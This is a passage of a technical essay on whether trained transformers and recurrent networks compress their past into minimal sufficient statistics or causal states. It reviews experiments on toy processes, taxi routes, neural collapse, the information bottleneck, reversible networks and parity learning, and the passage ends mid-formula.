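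A small informal experiment in 2026 applied this idea to a toy transformer. The result of the coin flip could still be decoded long after it had stopped mattering. To test whether the network still used it, the experimenter subtracted the average activation after tails from the average after heads and removed the resulting direction from the residual stream. This did not change the loss. The same operation raised the loss sharply when the coin still mattered, so it could remove information the network used.

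Narrowing the residual stream did not make the network drop the coin, probably because attention can read the original token again. The experimenter then used many coins over six successive periods. Narrower networks did lose some of the useless coins, starting with the oldest.

The result is too weak to support the experimenter's interpretation that the network discards coins by age instead of by relevance. If all the old coins are equally useless, a rule based on relevance doesn't determine which to drop first. A clearer test would compare two coins of the same age, only one of which still matters. The network might also still store the old coins while the decoder fails to recover them, because a narrow vector that stores many coins must represent them in overlapping directions, which are harder for a linear probe to separate.

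This is also one person's toy study, and the write-up gives no figures for the decoding accuracy, the loss or the widths. It is useful mainly for its design, which combines a known surplus with an erasure test and a check that the erasure works. The basic finding is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Random walks whose order doesn't matter

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) comes closer to explaining how a transformer discards part of its past. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it must end at the origin, and every path that does so is equally likely. The probabilities of its future moves then depend only on its position and the number of steps left, not on the order of its earlier moves.

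After seven moves, there are 16,384 possible paths but only 64 possible positions. The position has an entropy of about 4.4 bits, and a network that kept the whole path would hold 9.5 bits more than it needs.

In the trained transformers, the first attention layer gave nearly equal weight to all the moves so far. The values for left and right pointed in opposite directions, as did those for up and down, so opposite moves cancelled and the average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. This average doesn't depend on the order of the moves, so "right, right, up" and "up, right, right" give the same one. A separate part of the values encoded the time. The training didn't use weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), so weight decay can't explain the result.

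This mechanism is good evidence that attention removes most of the information about move order, but it doesn't show that attention removes all of it. The attention weights were only approximately equal, and each inequality leaves a small trace of which move came first. In a standard transformer, attention also adds its output to the residual stream without deleting what was there, so the latest move's vector remains unless something cancels it. Given the position after seven moves, the latest move alone carries about 1.85 bits of surplus information.

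The main numerical fit could not have detected either kind of remnant. A linear function of the time and the average displacement explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations after attention. But the fit used the average activation for each combination of position and time, which removes the differences between paths to the same point, so the reported figures would have been the same even if those differences had been large.

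The network also kept some information that it didn't need to predict the next step. In one version with obstacles, three positions allow the same next moves with the same probabilities, yet the activations after attention still differed between them. *Grid Walkers* describes this as a minor residue of incomplete compression. But the three positions lead to different later moves, so the information is needed to predict the whole future.

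Much of this information was harder to recover after the feedforward part. In a one-layer network with one head of width 64, trained on the version with obstacles, the R² for recovering time and displacement fell from 0.86 to 0.10. For the simplest version, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.79. These drops don't measure how much information the feedforward part removed, because it may just have transformed the coordinates nonlinearly.

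The same study trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted about equally well in most cases. Time and displacement explained less of the variance in their states, between 48% and 79%. This fit also used averages over all paths to a position, so the unexplained variance must come from a non-linear function of position and time, not from leftover information about the path.

### Five hidden processes in ten dimensions

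The strongest evidence that transformers are economical comes from the 2026 study of factored representations by Shai and colleagues. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3, with three possible outputs each, and two were Bloch Walk processes, with four each. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations had its own arbitrary token, so a token's label didn't show that it had five parts.

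A predictor could store its beliefs about the five processes separately or jointly. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so separate beliefs take 10 dimensions. A joint code, with a coordinate for every combination of the underlying states, varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Some of these account for little of the variance, so Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 95% of it. They found that the separate code needed 10 and the joint code needed 135.

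Describing the network's activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main network's width of 120 was too small for the full joint code, but networks of width 480, which had ample room for it, gave similar results. So did longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens. Training again used no weight decay.

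In a further experiment, real tokens had some probability of being replaced by random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and the more compact code of five separate beliefs no longer gives the best forecast. The networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded into more dimensions, which reduced the loss. The early bias toward few dimensions was therefore strong enough to delay better prediction.

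Some processes, such as Bloch Walk, need infinitely many hidden states in any classical model but only a few dimensions in a more general model that resembles quantum mechanics. In a related result, networks trained on such processes represented the beliefs of the smaller model, according to a 2025 summary by Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work.

When the processes are independent, the joint code is a set of products of the five separate beliefs. Each code determines the other, so both divide the pasts into the same classes and neither has surplus information. The experiment shows that the networks use the more compact arrangement of the same information, but it isn't evidence that they discard information or learn minimal sufficient statistics.

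The task gave them a reason to prefer it, too. In these data, the belief about each process corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that process's next output, so nothing in the beliefs is irrelevant to the next token. When the processes are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of five terms, one per process. Three of the terms can vary in two dimensions and two can vary in three, which makes

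3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions.

The correct output therefore needs at most 12 dimensions, apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities. A final vector with 135 substantial dimensions would contain many that a linear output layer couldn't use. The network's embedding of the 432 tokens also had about 12 dimensions of noticeable size.

The measure also leaves out 5% of the variance, which could still hold a lot of information.

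### Taxi routes that forget nothing useful and remember too much

In the coin experiment, the leftover information had no measurable effect on prediction, but Vafa and colleagues found a case in which equivalent pasts led to different predictions. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into sequences that gave an origin, a destination and then a direction at each intersection, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Only the current intersection and the destination determine which continuations are legal, so two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations.

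Three transformers were each trained on a different kind of route through the map: shortest paths, shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths (noisy shortest paths), and random walks. The shortest-path model had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection recovered by a probe | Distinction recall | Sequence compression |
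|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The random-walk model was almost perfect at separating different states (distinction recall), and a linear probe could nearly always find the current intersection. Yet the model gave different continuations after equivalent routes about half the time. A sufficient but non-minimal representation would produce similar results if some of its extra information affected the output.

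The shortest-path models are harder to interpret because they also failed at distinction. They had not learned the map properly, so their representations were probably neither sufficient nor minimal with respect to it.

The scores may understate the quality of the underlying representations for two reasons. The test used a probability threshold of 1% for accepting a token, so a change from 0.9% to 1.1% can turn agreement into disagreement. Also, the states of the map specify which turns are legal, whereas the causal states of the data specify how likely the turns are. With noisy shortest paths, for example, the route so far may be evidence of how the street lengths had changed, which a good predictor could use to forecast the rest of the route.

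The differences still had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random. They also tried to reconstruct a map from each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained impossible streets. It was also further from the real map than one drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, so the model's mistakes were more than occasional random errors.

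The kind of training data also mattered in the board game Othello. When two openings led to the same board, a model trained on championship games usually treated them differently, while a model trained on randomly generated games did well. Large language models also did poorly on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but its compression score was 0.21 when different statements left the same seatings possible. GPT-4 had not been trained to predict these puzzles specifically, so this result is weaker evidence about training than the taxi and Othello results.

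### How a compact representation can keep old coins

The ten-dimensional result and the coin result can both hold in the same network. Suppose ten directions of the residual stream, each with a variance of 1, carry beliefs, and twenty more each store one old coin flip as +0.1 or −0.1. Each coin adds a variance of 0.01, so the twenty together account for 0.2 of the total variance of 10.2, or about 2%.

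Nine principal components capture 88% of this variance and ten capture 98%, so a count at the 95% threshold gives ten dimensions, the same number as without the coins. But a linear probe can recover all twenty coins without error, because it can give a small coordinate a large weight. The representation therefore has 20 bits of surplus information. If no later layer uses the directions that encode the coins, removing them does not change the loss.

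The same reasoning applies to the walkers. The attention weights are nearly equal, so equivalent paths differ only slightly and the position can be fit almost perfectly. Because the weights are not exactly equal, some information about the order of the steps remains.

It is still partly a guess that trained networks look like this, because these experiments did not measure both how much variance the unneeded information takes up and how well a probe can read it in the same network. The study with five processes measured variance, but its data contained little unneeded information. The coin experiment reported no variances. One could add to the five-process data a few coins that stop mattering, then measure both quantities for those coins.

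Large language models provide only a rough check. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts with the same worked examples and the same correct answer, but different separators, such as an arrow and a colon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the vectors at the separators of paired translation prompts grew from 0.69 after the first layer to 4.20 after the last. For arithmetic prompts, it grew from 0.79 to 8.25. The model did not merge prompts just because they had the same answer. But the separator helps predict the format of any later examples, so it isn't surplus, and the raw distances don't measure how much of the variance it accounts for.

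The taxi models fit less well with the picture of small, unused directions, because their leftover information changed the output. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The map has about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, and the shortest-path data contained 120 million tokens, or fewer than six per combination. That gives a model little opportunity to learn that two routes are equivalent. The random-walk data had about 224 tokens per combination and produced the best compression score. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy shortest paths had about 81 per combination and produced the worst score.

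The small synthetic processes, by contrast, constantly repeat the same few states, so training can repeatedly correct predictions that depend on irrelevant details.

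## What still pushes a transformer to compress?

Parity and run length predict the even process equally well if the predictor knows the true probabilities. A trained network has to estimate them, and the estimates get worse as a statistic divides the data more finely. A shortage of data may therefore lead a transformer to merge equivalent pasts. Narrow vectors, weight penalties and the path that gradient descent takes may also do so. Most of these pressures affect the final vector more directly than the cache.

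### Fewer examples of each state

Suppose a predictor learns a table with a separate estimate for each run length, using 3,000 tokens of the even process. Run length 0 occurs about 1,000 times, but lengths 9 and 10 occur about 31 times each, and lengths 19 and 20 about once each. After a run of 10, the estimated chance of a 0 has a standard error of 0.09. After a run of 20, the estimate rests on a single example, so it is either 0 or 1, although the true value is 1/2.

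A table with two entries, "even" and "odd", has about 2,000 examples of the coin flip, which cuts the standard error to 0.011. The table also works for run lengths that never occurred in training.

With n tokens of data and sensible smoothing, each separate entry adds roughly 0.72/n bits to the expected loss per token. (A rare entry has a larger error but affects fewer predictions, and the two effects cancel.) For 3,000 tokens, the total is about 0.0005 bits for the two parities and 0.005 bits for the 20 or so run lengths that occur. With three million tokens, the added loss from keeping run lengths separate falls to about 0.00001 bits. Tables of whole histories do much worse, because there are roughly 20,000 typical histories of 20 tokens and most of those in the 3,000-token sample would occur only once.

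Unlike a table, a neural network can ignore part of what it stores. If its vector contains both parity and run length but the output layer uses only parity, the network pools the examples just as well as if the run length were absent. Limited data therefore penalises predictions that depend on irrelevant details, but doesn't penalise storing them. This pressure could have helped the taxi models, whose continuations differed after equivalent routes. It would not push a model to discard the old coin flips whose removal left the loss unchanged.

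*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves bounds on generalisation error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. These bounds grow with the amount of unnecessary information in hidden layers, so reducing that information is one way to control the error, though according to the paper it isn't a necessary one.

### The pull of the output layer

The output layer has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final vector. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out which arrangement of final vectors this favours. They replaced the network with a simpler problem in which each context's final vector can take any value, and minimised

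loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared lengths of all token vectors and final vectors),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In this problem, any part of a final vector that doesn't affect the scores adds length without lowering the loss, so the best solution leaves it out. Two equally common contexts with the same next-token probabilities get exactly the same vector. This creates pressure towards a minimal sufficient statistic, but only for the next token. In the random–random–XOR process, that pressure would merge the three causal states that lead to a coin flip, although their futures differ.

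The paper's main result is that as λ shrinks to zero, which stands in for very long training, contexts that allow the same set of next tokens converge to the same direction, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ. For example, with a vocabulary of a, b and c, one context might lead to a with probability 0.9 and to b with probability 0.1, while another has these two reversed and neither ever leads to c. To get the odds right, the scores of a and b must differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, with opposite signs in the two contexts. But the true probability of c is zero, so the gap between its score and the others grows without limit. The difference between the two contexts' score vectors stays the same size as the vectors get longer, so the angle between them shrinks. With the mean subtracted, the vectors are about 42 degrees apart when the gap averages 5, and about 11 degrees apart when it averages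 20.

A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories matched the predicted angles well. It had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and vectors with 128 coordinates, and it was trained until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. But large language models have far more tokens than vector coordinates, and their loss never gets that close to the minimum. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this analysis and finds that the main directions of the pattern of possible next tokens correspond to concepts.

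Training usually penalises weights, not the vectors they produce. In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay factor. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a factor of 0.1, a weight that never affects the loss shrinks to about 5% of its size over 100,000 steps. With a factor of 0.0005, it keeps more than 98% of its size. If the same weights also carry useful information, training on the loss counteracts the shrinkage. Weight decay therefore weakens surplus information slowly, and only where the weights that carry it don't also carry useful information.

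### Neural collapse in language models

In image classifiers trained well beyond zero error, the last-layer vectors of all images in a class tend to converge to one point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) looked for it in 230 small language models trained on children's stories. They grouped contexts by the token that actually came next and measured how much the final vectors varied within each group, relative to the distances between groups.

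The variation fell with greater width, longer training and stronger weight decay, and to a lesser extent with greater depth. Models with less variation also had lower validation loss. This relationship also held weakly (R² = 0.19) among 21 copies of one small model that differed only in training data order.

Collapse was only partial, and a good predictor can't collapse completely by this measure, because the same context can have different next tokens and so belong to more than one group. For example, more than half of the training sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those cases. The falling variation is also weak evidence that the models discard surplus information, since better predictions alone would make contexts with the same next token look more alike.

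Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Structure Before Collapse*, training transformers on artificial languages with a single prediction per input. In the simplest language, an input consists of an ID number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, and the answer is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each of the 800 inputs has a different ID number. An input contains about 6.6 bits of information beyond its label.

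Early in training, the final vectors reflected shared attributes, so red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. Over 10,000 passes through the data, the vectors for each label moved closer together and the labels moved towards equal distances from one another, especially in larger models. Only the first change reduces surplus information, because the second rearranges the labels without merging any pasts.

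The label pattern was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still show the shared attributes. That fits with this pressure acting mainly on the final vector, which later positions never attend to. But an experiment with one prediction per input can't show what happens to information that later positions use. Language models also usually see their data only once or a few times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their 2026 results carry over to that setting.

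### Why attention can refill a narrow vector

A narrow residual stream has fewer directions for storing separate facts. If it is too narrow to hold them all, training should keep the facts that lower the loss and discard others. Shai and colleagues suggest that this pressure is extreme for the largest language models, which have to represent an enormous variety of text in vectors of limited width.

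But the limit applies to each position separately. A transformer's vector at one position might have room for the parity of the current run of 1s but not for the run's length. The next position can still look up the last 0 in the cache, so the network as a whole can retain information that a single narrow vector loses.

The experiments also don't suggest that narrow networks compress best. In Wu and Papyan's models, the vectors for each next token were more tightly clustered in wider networks. In the 2026 experiments on artificial languages, the largest models came closest to separating the labels equally. In a language with 16 labels, models of width 8 and 16 kept more of the coarser category pattern than wider models did. Sixteen equally distant points need 15 dimensions, so limited width can prevent a network from fully separating the labels without necessarily making it discard irrelevant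 details.

### Gradient descent learns strong directions first

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes and found that the models' representations fell to about ten dimensions early in training. This suggests a bias in gradient descent itself, since neither narrow vectors nor weight decay can explain the drop.

Two linear layers in a row show how gradient descent can favour a few dimensions. Suppose that one direction in the data needs a total strength of σ, that each layer contributes equally, and that the current strength is s. With squared error as the loss, very small training steps give

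ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The factor s makes growth slow while a direction is weak. Starting from s = 0.001, a direction with σ = 1 reaches half its final strength at about t = 3.5, and one with σ = 0.1 at about t = 23. The network therefore uses only the most important directions at first, although it has room for others.

A useless direction has σ = 0. Its strength also decreases, but so slowly that by t = 23 it has lost less than 5%. By then the first direction has grown a thousandfold, so the useless direction accounts for a negligible share of the variance. A real transformer is neither linear nor trained on squared error, but the example shows how gradient descent can produce a compact representation without erasing anything.

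This kind of simplicity can arise without attention. Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the early grouping by shared attributes, and the later separation by label, in a model that adds up token vectors and scales the result to length 1. They also proved, under assumptions about the starting weights, that the first gradient step favours grouping by attributes.

### Does good prediction need forgetting?

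None of the four pressures rules out a network that predicts well and still has surplus information. Researchers have long disputed whether a network must discard that information to learn successfully.

One side draws on the information bottleneck, a method that looks for a representation Z of an input X that says as much as possible about a target Y while saying little else about X. It minimises

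I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. When β is very large, the best Z is a minimal sufficient statistic for Y.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that deep networks do something like this minimisation on their own. In their account, the hidden layers first gain information about both input and target, then lose information about the input over a much longer phase. This loss was supposed to result from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small sample of the data at each step, and to explain why the networks generalise.

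Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the original experiment on a small network with 12 binary inputs. They saw both phases with the tanh activation function but not with ReLU. The difference came from how they measured information. Like Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, they sorted each unit's activity into bins. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so as the weights grow, most activities end up in the two outermost bins and the measured information about the input falls to about 1 bit per unit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its activities keep spreading out.

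The information about a continuous input is generally infinite in such a network unless binning or noise is added. For text, which is discrete, the true value is finite but equally uninformative. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the final vector almost surely determines the prompt, so its information about the prompt is the same before, during and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the original causal argument about generalisation as heuristic and notes that the measured values were substitutes for true mutual information.

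The experiments probably measured clustering. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added noise inside the network, which makes the information finite. This information then fell during training as the representations of examples from the same class drew closer together. They also found evidence that this compression may not cause generalisation. Saxe and colleagues found networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed without generalising. Training on all the data at once also produced about as much compression as training on random samples, which is evidence against randomness as the cause. In 2023, the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* still described the results on compression as inconsistent.

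One of Saxe and colleagues' results supports a limited kind of forgetting. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layer's information about them fell while the network was learning to use the others, though its total information about the input could still rise. Learning can therefore suppress noise without a separate compression phase, at least at the precision used for the measurement.

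Conklin, Hosking and colleagues make the newest case for the bottleneck view in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026). They followed the OLMo2 language models through training and estimated how much the directions of the models' vectors revealed about nearby tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the current token and the next token rose at first. Information about the current token then fell, while information about the next stayed roughly constant. The 1-billion-parameter model showed only the first phase. Across 47 models, the ratio of next-token to current-token information correlated with average benchmark scores (r = 0.52).

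These measurements provide little evidence about surplus information from the distant past, because the main results concern single tokens and the longest stretch considered was four tokens, in contexts of up to 512. The share of information about the current token may also fall because the model holds more information about that token's context. In better models, a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about groups of two to four, so the trend could come from replacing one kind of information with another.

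### Image classifiers that keep everything

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested the need for forgetting by building an image classifier that can't discard anything before its final stage. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y. It computes some function F of y and adds the result to x, so that the new pair is

y and x + F(y).

To undo the block, one computes F(y) again and subtracts it. F can be any function, however much information it loses, because y is still available. The blocks also rearrange pixels, which is reversible too. Only the last stage, which averages over the image and calculates class scores, loses information.

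On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version had an error rate of 24.7%, the same as a conventional network. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information in its hidden layers, even on a large and varied task. Images of the same class still moved closer together from layer to layer, so clustering doesn't require discarding information either.

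The first version that kept everything had 181 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the conventional network. A second version had only 29 million, but its error rate was 26.7%, 1.5 points worse than that of a similar network of about the same size that could discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues thought further engineering could probably narrow the gap.

### Memory cost and computing cost

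Causal states minimise the information that a predictor has to store, but the predictor that stores the least doesn't always need the least computation. For the even process, a transformer that passed the causal state up through its layers would need one layer per token. Looking up the last 0 takes only a single layer, but it can retain the run length as surplus information.

Removing the run length wouldn't change the next-token loss, so there is little pressure to learn the extra weights that would cancel it. The circuit that copies only the last 0's odd–even mark needs just one lookup, as does the circuit that keeps the run length, so a preference for shallow computation doesn't determine which one training produces.

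A transformer also saves no computation by storing less information in its cache. After 100 tokens, the cache is the same size whether its entries encode the full history or repeat a single bit, and attention at every layer still compares the current query with all 100 keys. A large cache makes the model more expensive to run, but the training loss doesn't include that expense.

In the invertible image classifier, every detail must pass through every layer before the last, which may partly explain the smaller version's higher error. A transformer can leave old details at the positions where they first appeared and retrieve them only if a later prediction depends on them. Its most efficient computation can therefore keep far more of the past than the causal state does.

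## Does a recurrent state force compression to causal states?

A recurrent network has to keep any information it will use later in one fixed-size vector and preserve it through every update, whereas a transformer can leave old details at the positions where they first appeared. This makes a recurrent network a better candidate for learning the causal states and nothing more. But the architecture only guarantees that an accurate network's state holds enough information to make its predictions. Recurrent networks do merge some, but not all, equivalent pasts in training, mostly because of how gradient descent behaves.

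### The only route from past to future

Write h for the current recurrent state and T for the learned function that updates it. If the network gives the correct next-token probabilities at every position, then

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | past) = P(x₁ | h) · P(x₂ | T(h, x₁)) · P(x₃ | T(T(h, x₁), x₂)),

and the product continues in the same way. On the right-hand side, the past appears only through h, so h is sufficient for the whole future. The same product for a transformer needed the key-value cache as well as the final vector. The general rule appears in Shalizi and Shalizi, *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*: a statistic that is sufficient for the next token, and that one can update from its old value and the new token, is sufficient for the whole future.

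In the random–random–XOR process, a transformer's final vector could merge all the states that lead to a coin flip. A recurrent state that merged them would distinguish only "fair coin", "certain 0" and "certain 1", and the network couldn't update it correctly. When the network reads a 0 in "fair coin", the next bit is another coin flip if that 0 is the first bit of the cycle, a certain 0 if it follows a first bit of 0, and a certain 1 if it follows a first bit of 1. "Fair coin" therefore has to split into three states, which gives the five causal states and raises the entropy from 1.252 to 2.252 bits.

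Shalizi and Shalizi use this kind of splitting to estimate causal states from data. Their algorithm first groups pasts into classes that suffice to predict the next token, then splits them until the current class and the next token determine the next class. Given enough data and a few assumptions about the process, it converges on the minimal partition because it starts with a single class and splits only when necessary, whereas gradient descent has no rule that prevents unnecessary splits.

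The recurrent state only has to support the predictions that training scores. After the eighth token of a ten-token string, it has to support two more predictions, and training doesn't constrain the prediction of an eleventh token.

A fixed prediction horizon is not enough either, as Wang and Dai (2026) show in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*. In their example, a sequence consists of three random bits followed by a copy of the first, and the horizon is two tokens. After the first bit, the next two tokens don't depend on it, so the minimal state for that horizon discards it. One token later, the copy is within the horizon, but the state no longer contains the bit needed to predict it. Causal states avoid this problem because they preserve the information needed to predict the entire future.

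### Which refinements can a network update?

A recurrent model's past inputs can affect its later predictions only through its state, so the state must be a sufficient statistic of the past. But many refinements of the causal states are sufficient. The model must also compute each new state from the previous state and the new input, which rules out some of these refinements.

A state for the even process could hold the parity of the current run of 1s and the token three places back. This pair is sufficient because it determines the causal state, but no network could use it as its recurrent state, because the pair and the next token don't always determine the next pair. For pasts that end in 0 0 0 0 and 0 1 1 0, the parity is even and the token three places back is 0. If another 0 arrives, the token three places back is still 0 in the first case but becomes 1 in the second.

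To update the pair, the network must also store the tokens in between. It then holds a queue of four tokens and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

| What the state holds | Can it be updated? | Surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 0 |
| Run length modulo 4 | yes | 0.92 bits |
| Run length | yes | 2 bits |
| Parity and the token three places back | no | 0.92 bits |
| Parity and the last four tokens | yes | 2.67 bits |

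In this case the need to update increases the surplus, because a network that keeps one old token has to keep the newer ones too. This requirement also allows infinitely many refinements, such as the run length modulo any even number.

Statisticians have studied this condition since *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (Bahadur, 1954) extended the theory of sufficiency to experiments in which observations arrive one at a time. The relevant property is transitivity, which means that a statistic's current value predicts its next value as well as all the data so far do. *A Note on Bahadur's Transitivity* (Greenshtein, 1993) summarises the result that, for some sequential problems, one can base inference on sufficient and transitive statistics without loss. Sufficiency here concerns an unknown parameter, not future tokens. *On-line predictive linear regression* uses a stricter version,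 algebraic transitivity, in which each statistic is a function of the previous one and the new observation, as a recurrent network's state is.

A transformer's vector has no such restriction, so it can hold the parity and the token three places back without the tokens in between, because an attention head can fetch that token at each position. A transformer can also separate two pasts again after giving them the same final vector, as in the example with the strings ACA and BCB. A recurrent network can't do this, because once two pasts reach the same state, the same later tokens lead to the same later states.

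### How much room does a fixed-size state have?

Exact prediction of the even process takes 0.918 bits of memory. A state of 64 units at 16 bits each can hold 1,024 bits, over a thousand times as much.

With an efficient code, 1,024 bits would be enough to store the entire history of the even process for about 1,500 tokens. After that, the network would have to lose 2/3 of a bit for every token it reads, but it could still carry more than 1,000 bits of surplus indefinitely. A fixed size therefore puts a ceiling on surplus information without pushing it to zero. (Natural text raises the opposite problem, since a state may be too small for everything that prediction needs.)

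Real networks use their units less efficiently. *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) measured the memory of LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what they keep. The networks read a random string over eight possible tokens, then had to output it in reverse. Those with 8 or 16 units stored between 1.8 and 2.5 bits per unit, after subtracting what guessing would achieve. At 2 bits per unit, a 64-unit state would hold 128 bits, enough for about 190 tokens of the even process. That is an eighth of 1,024 bits, but about 140 times what prediction needs.

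Trained recurrent networks appear to use some of this spare capacity. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (Dong, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) compared how much information networks retained about the past with how much of it helped predict the future. The networks did not compress optimally and extracted information about the past that was irrelevant to the future.

### Networks that cannot forget

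The limit on how much a recurrent state can store matters once the network reaches it. The invertible image classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues kept every detail of its input and lost little accuracy, but it only had to hold one image at a time, whereas a recurrent network receives new input at every step.

MacKay and colleagues wanted reversible recurrent networks because training doesn't need to store all the states if each one can be computed from the next. They started with the gated recurrent unit, which multiplies each number in its state by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding new content. With limited precision, this multiplication destroys information. For example, halving a number drops its last binary digit.

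The version that can't forget leaves out the multiplication. It only adds to each half of its state a quantity computed from the other half and the new token, so subtraction reverses the step, as in the image classifier.

The reversible network was tested on a task where it only had to repeat each token one step later. An ordinary network can do this by remembering one token at a time, which takes 3 bits if there are eight equally likely tokens. But the reversible network's final state must contain the entire input, because running the network backwards recovers every token. For 50 tokens, that is 150 bits. The network got an average of 18.6 of the 50 tokens right with 8 units, 27.3 with 16 units, and 47.9 with 32 units. Guessing would get about 6 right.

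Models without forgetting also did poorly at language modelling. The best one reached a perplexity of 110 on its training text, whereas even heavily regularised ordinary networks could reach 50. Lack of room in the state may not be the only cause, because the numbers in it also grew very quickly and made training unstable.

Reversible networks that could forget, storing the lost digits elsewhere, did about as well as ordinary ones on the same text. MacKay and colleagues then limited how much each unit could forget. With a limit of 2 bits per unit per step, a one-layer network had a validation perplexity of 82.2, close to the 81.5 with no limit. A limit of 1 bit raised it to 86.0. The network had 650 units, so even the stricter limit let it discard 650 bits per word, far more than a word conveys. It probably did worse because its units forgot too slowly, since each had to keep at least half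 of its old value at every step.

Recurrent networks therefore have to forget quickly. But they only have to discard enough to make room for new input, which is much less than everything that prediction doesn't use.

### Learning parity from short strings

To test whether training compresses a network's internal states more than its capacity requires, one can give it a task with very few causal states and track its internal states during training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) did this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even or odd number of 1s, which requires two states. The training set was all 2,046 strings of up to ten digits.

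At several points in training, they converted the network into an automaton. They treated each string's vector as a state, merged states whose vectors were nearly identical, and took the transitions from the network's updates.

The automaton had few states at first, because the small initial weights kept the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. The tree gave the right answer for all the training strings but had no branches for longer ones. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged that every transition led back to an existing state, the error dropped suddenly for strings of all lengths, including those with 10,000 digits.

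Limited capacity can't explain the merging, since labelling all 2,046 strings takes only 11 bits. Training used no weight decay or other regularisation. Merging wasn't needed to reduce the loss either, because the full tree already fitted the training strings.

### When do two states merge?

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a model of two strings whose vectors are already close. The training data contain N ways to continue both strings. For each continuation, the model treats the final output as a smooth function of the vector and approximates it by a straight line. Gradient descent can then reduce the error by moving the vectors or by changing the slopes of these lines.

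In their equations, one quantity stays constant throughout training:

distance² − N · r · slope².

Here distance is the gap between the two vectors, slope² is the average squared change in output per unit of distance, and r is the learning speed of the vectors relative to that of the output functions.

Suppose the two strings should give the same output after every continuation. At zero loss, any distance between their vectors can't affect the output, so either the distance or the slope must be zero. If the constant is negative, the slope can't be zero, so the vectors merge. If the constant is positive, the distance can't be zero, so the slope must be, and the vectors stay separate without affecting the output.

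For example, suppose r = 1, the initial squared distance is 0.04, and the initial squared slope is 0.01. With ten shared continuations, the constant is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, and the vectors merge. With two, the constant is 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02, and the vectors end up a squared distance of 0.02 apart, a difference that no output uses. Both networks predict perfectly, but only the one with two shared continuations has surplus information.

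If two strings should give different outputs after some continuation, their vectors must stay distinct, because a single vector can't produce both outputs. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of strings whose vectors merged required the same output after every continuation.

The model also predicts which pairs merge first. Suppose that each application of the initial update shrinks distances by an average factor G, which is less than 1 when the initial weights are small. The condition for merging is then roughly

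C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ,

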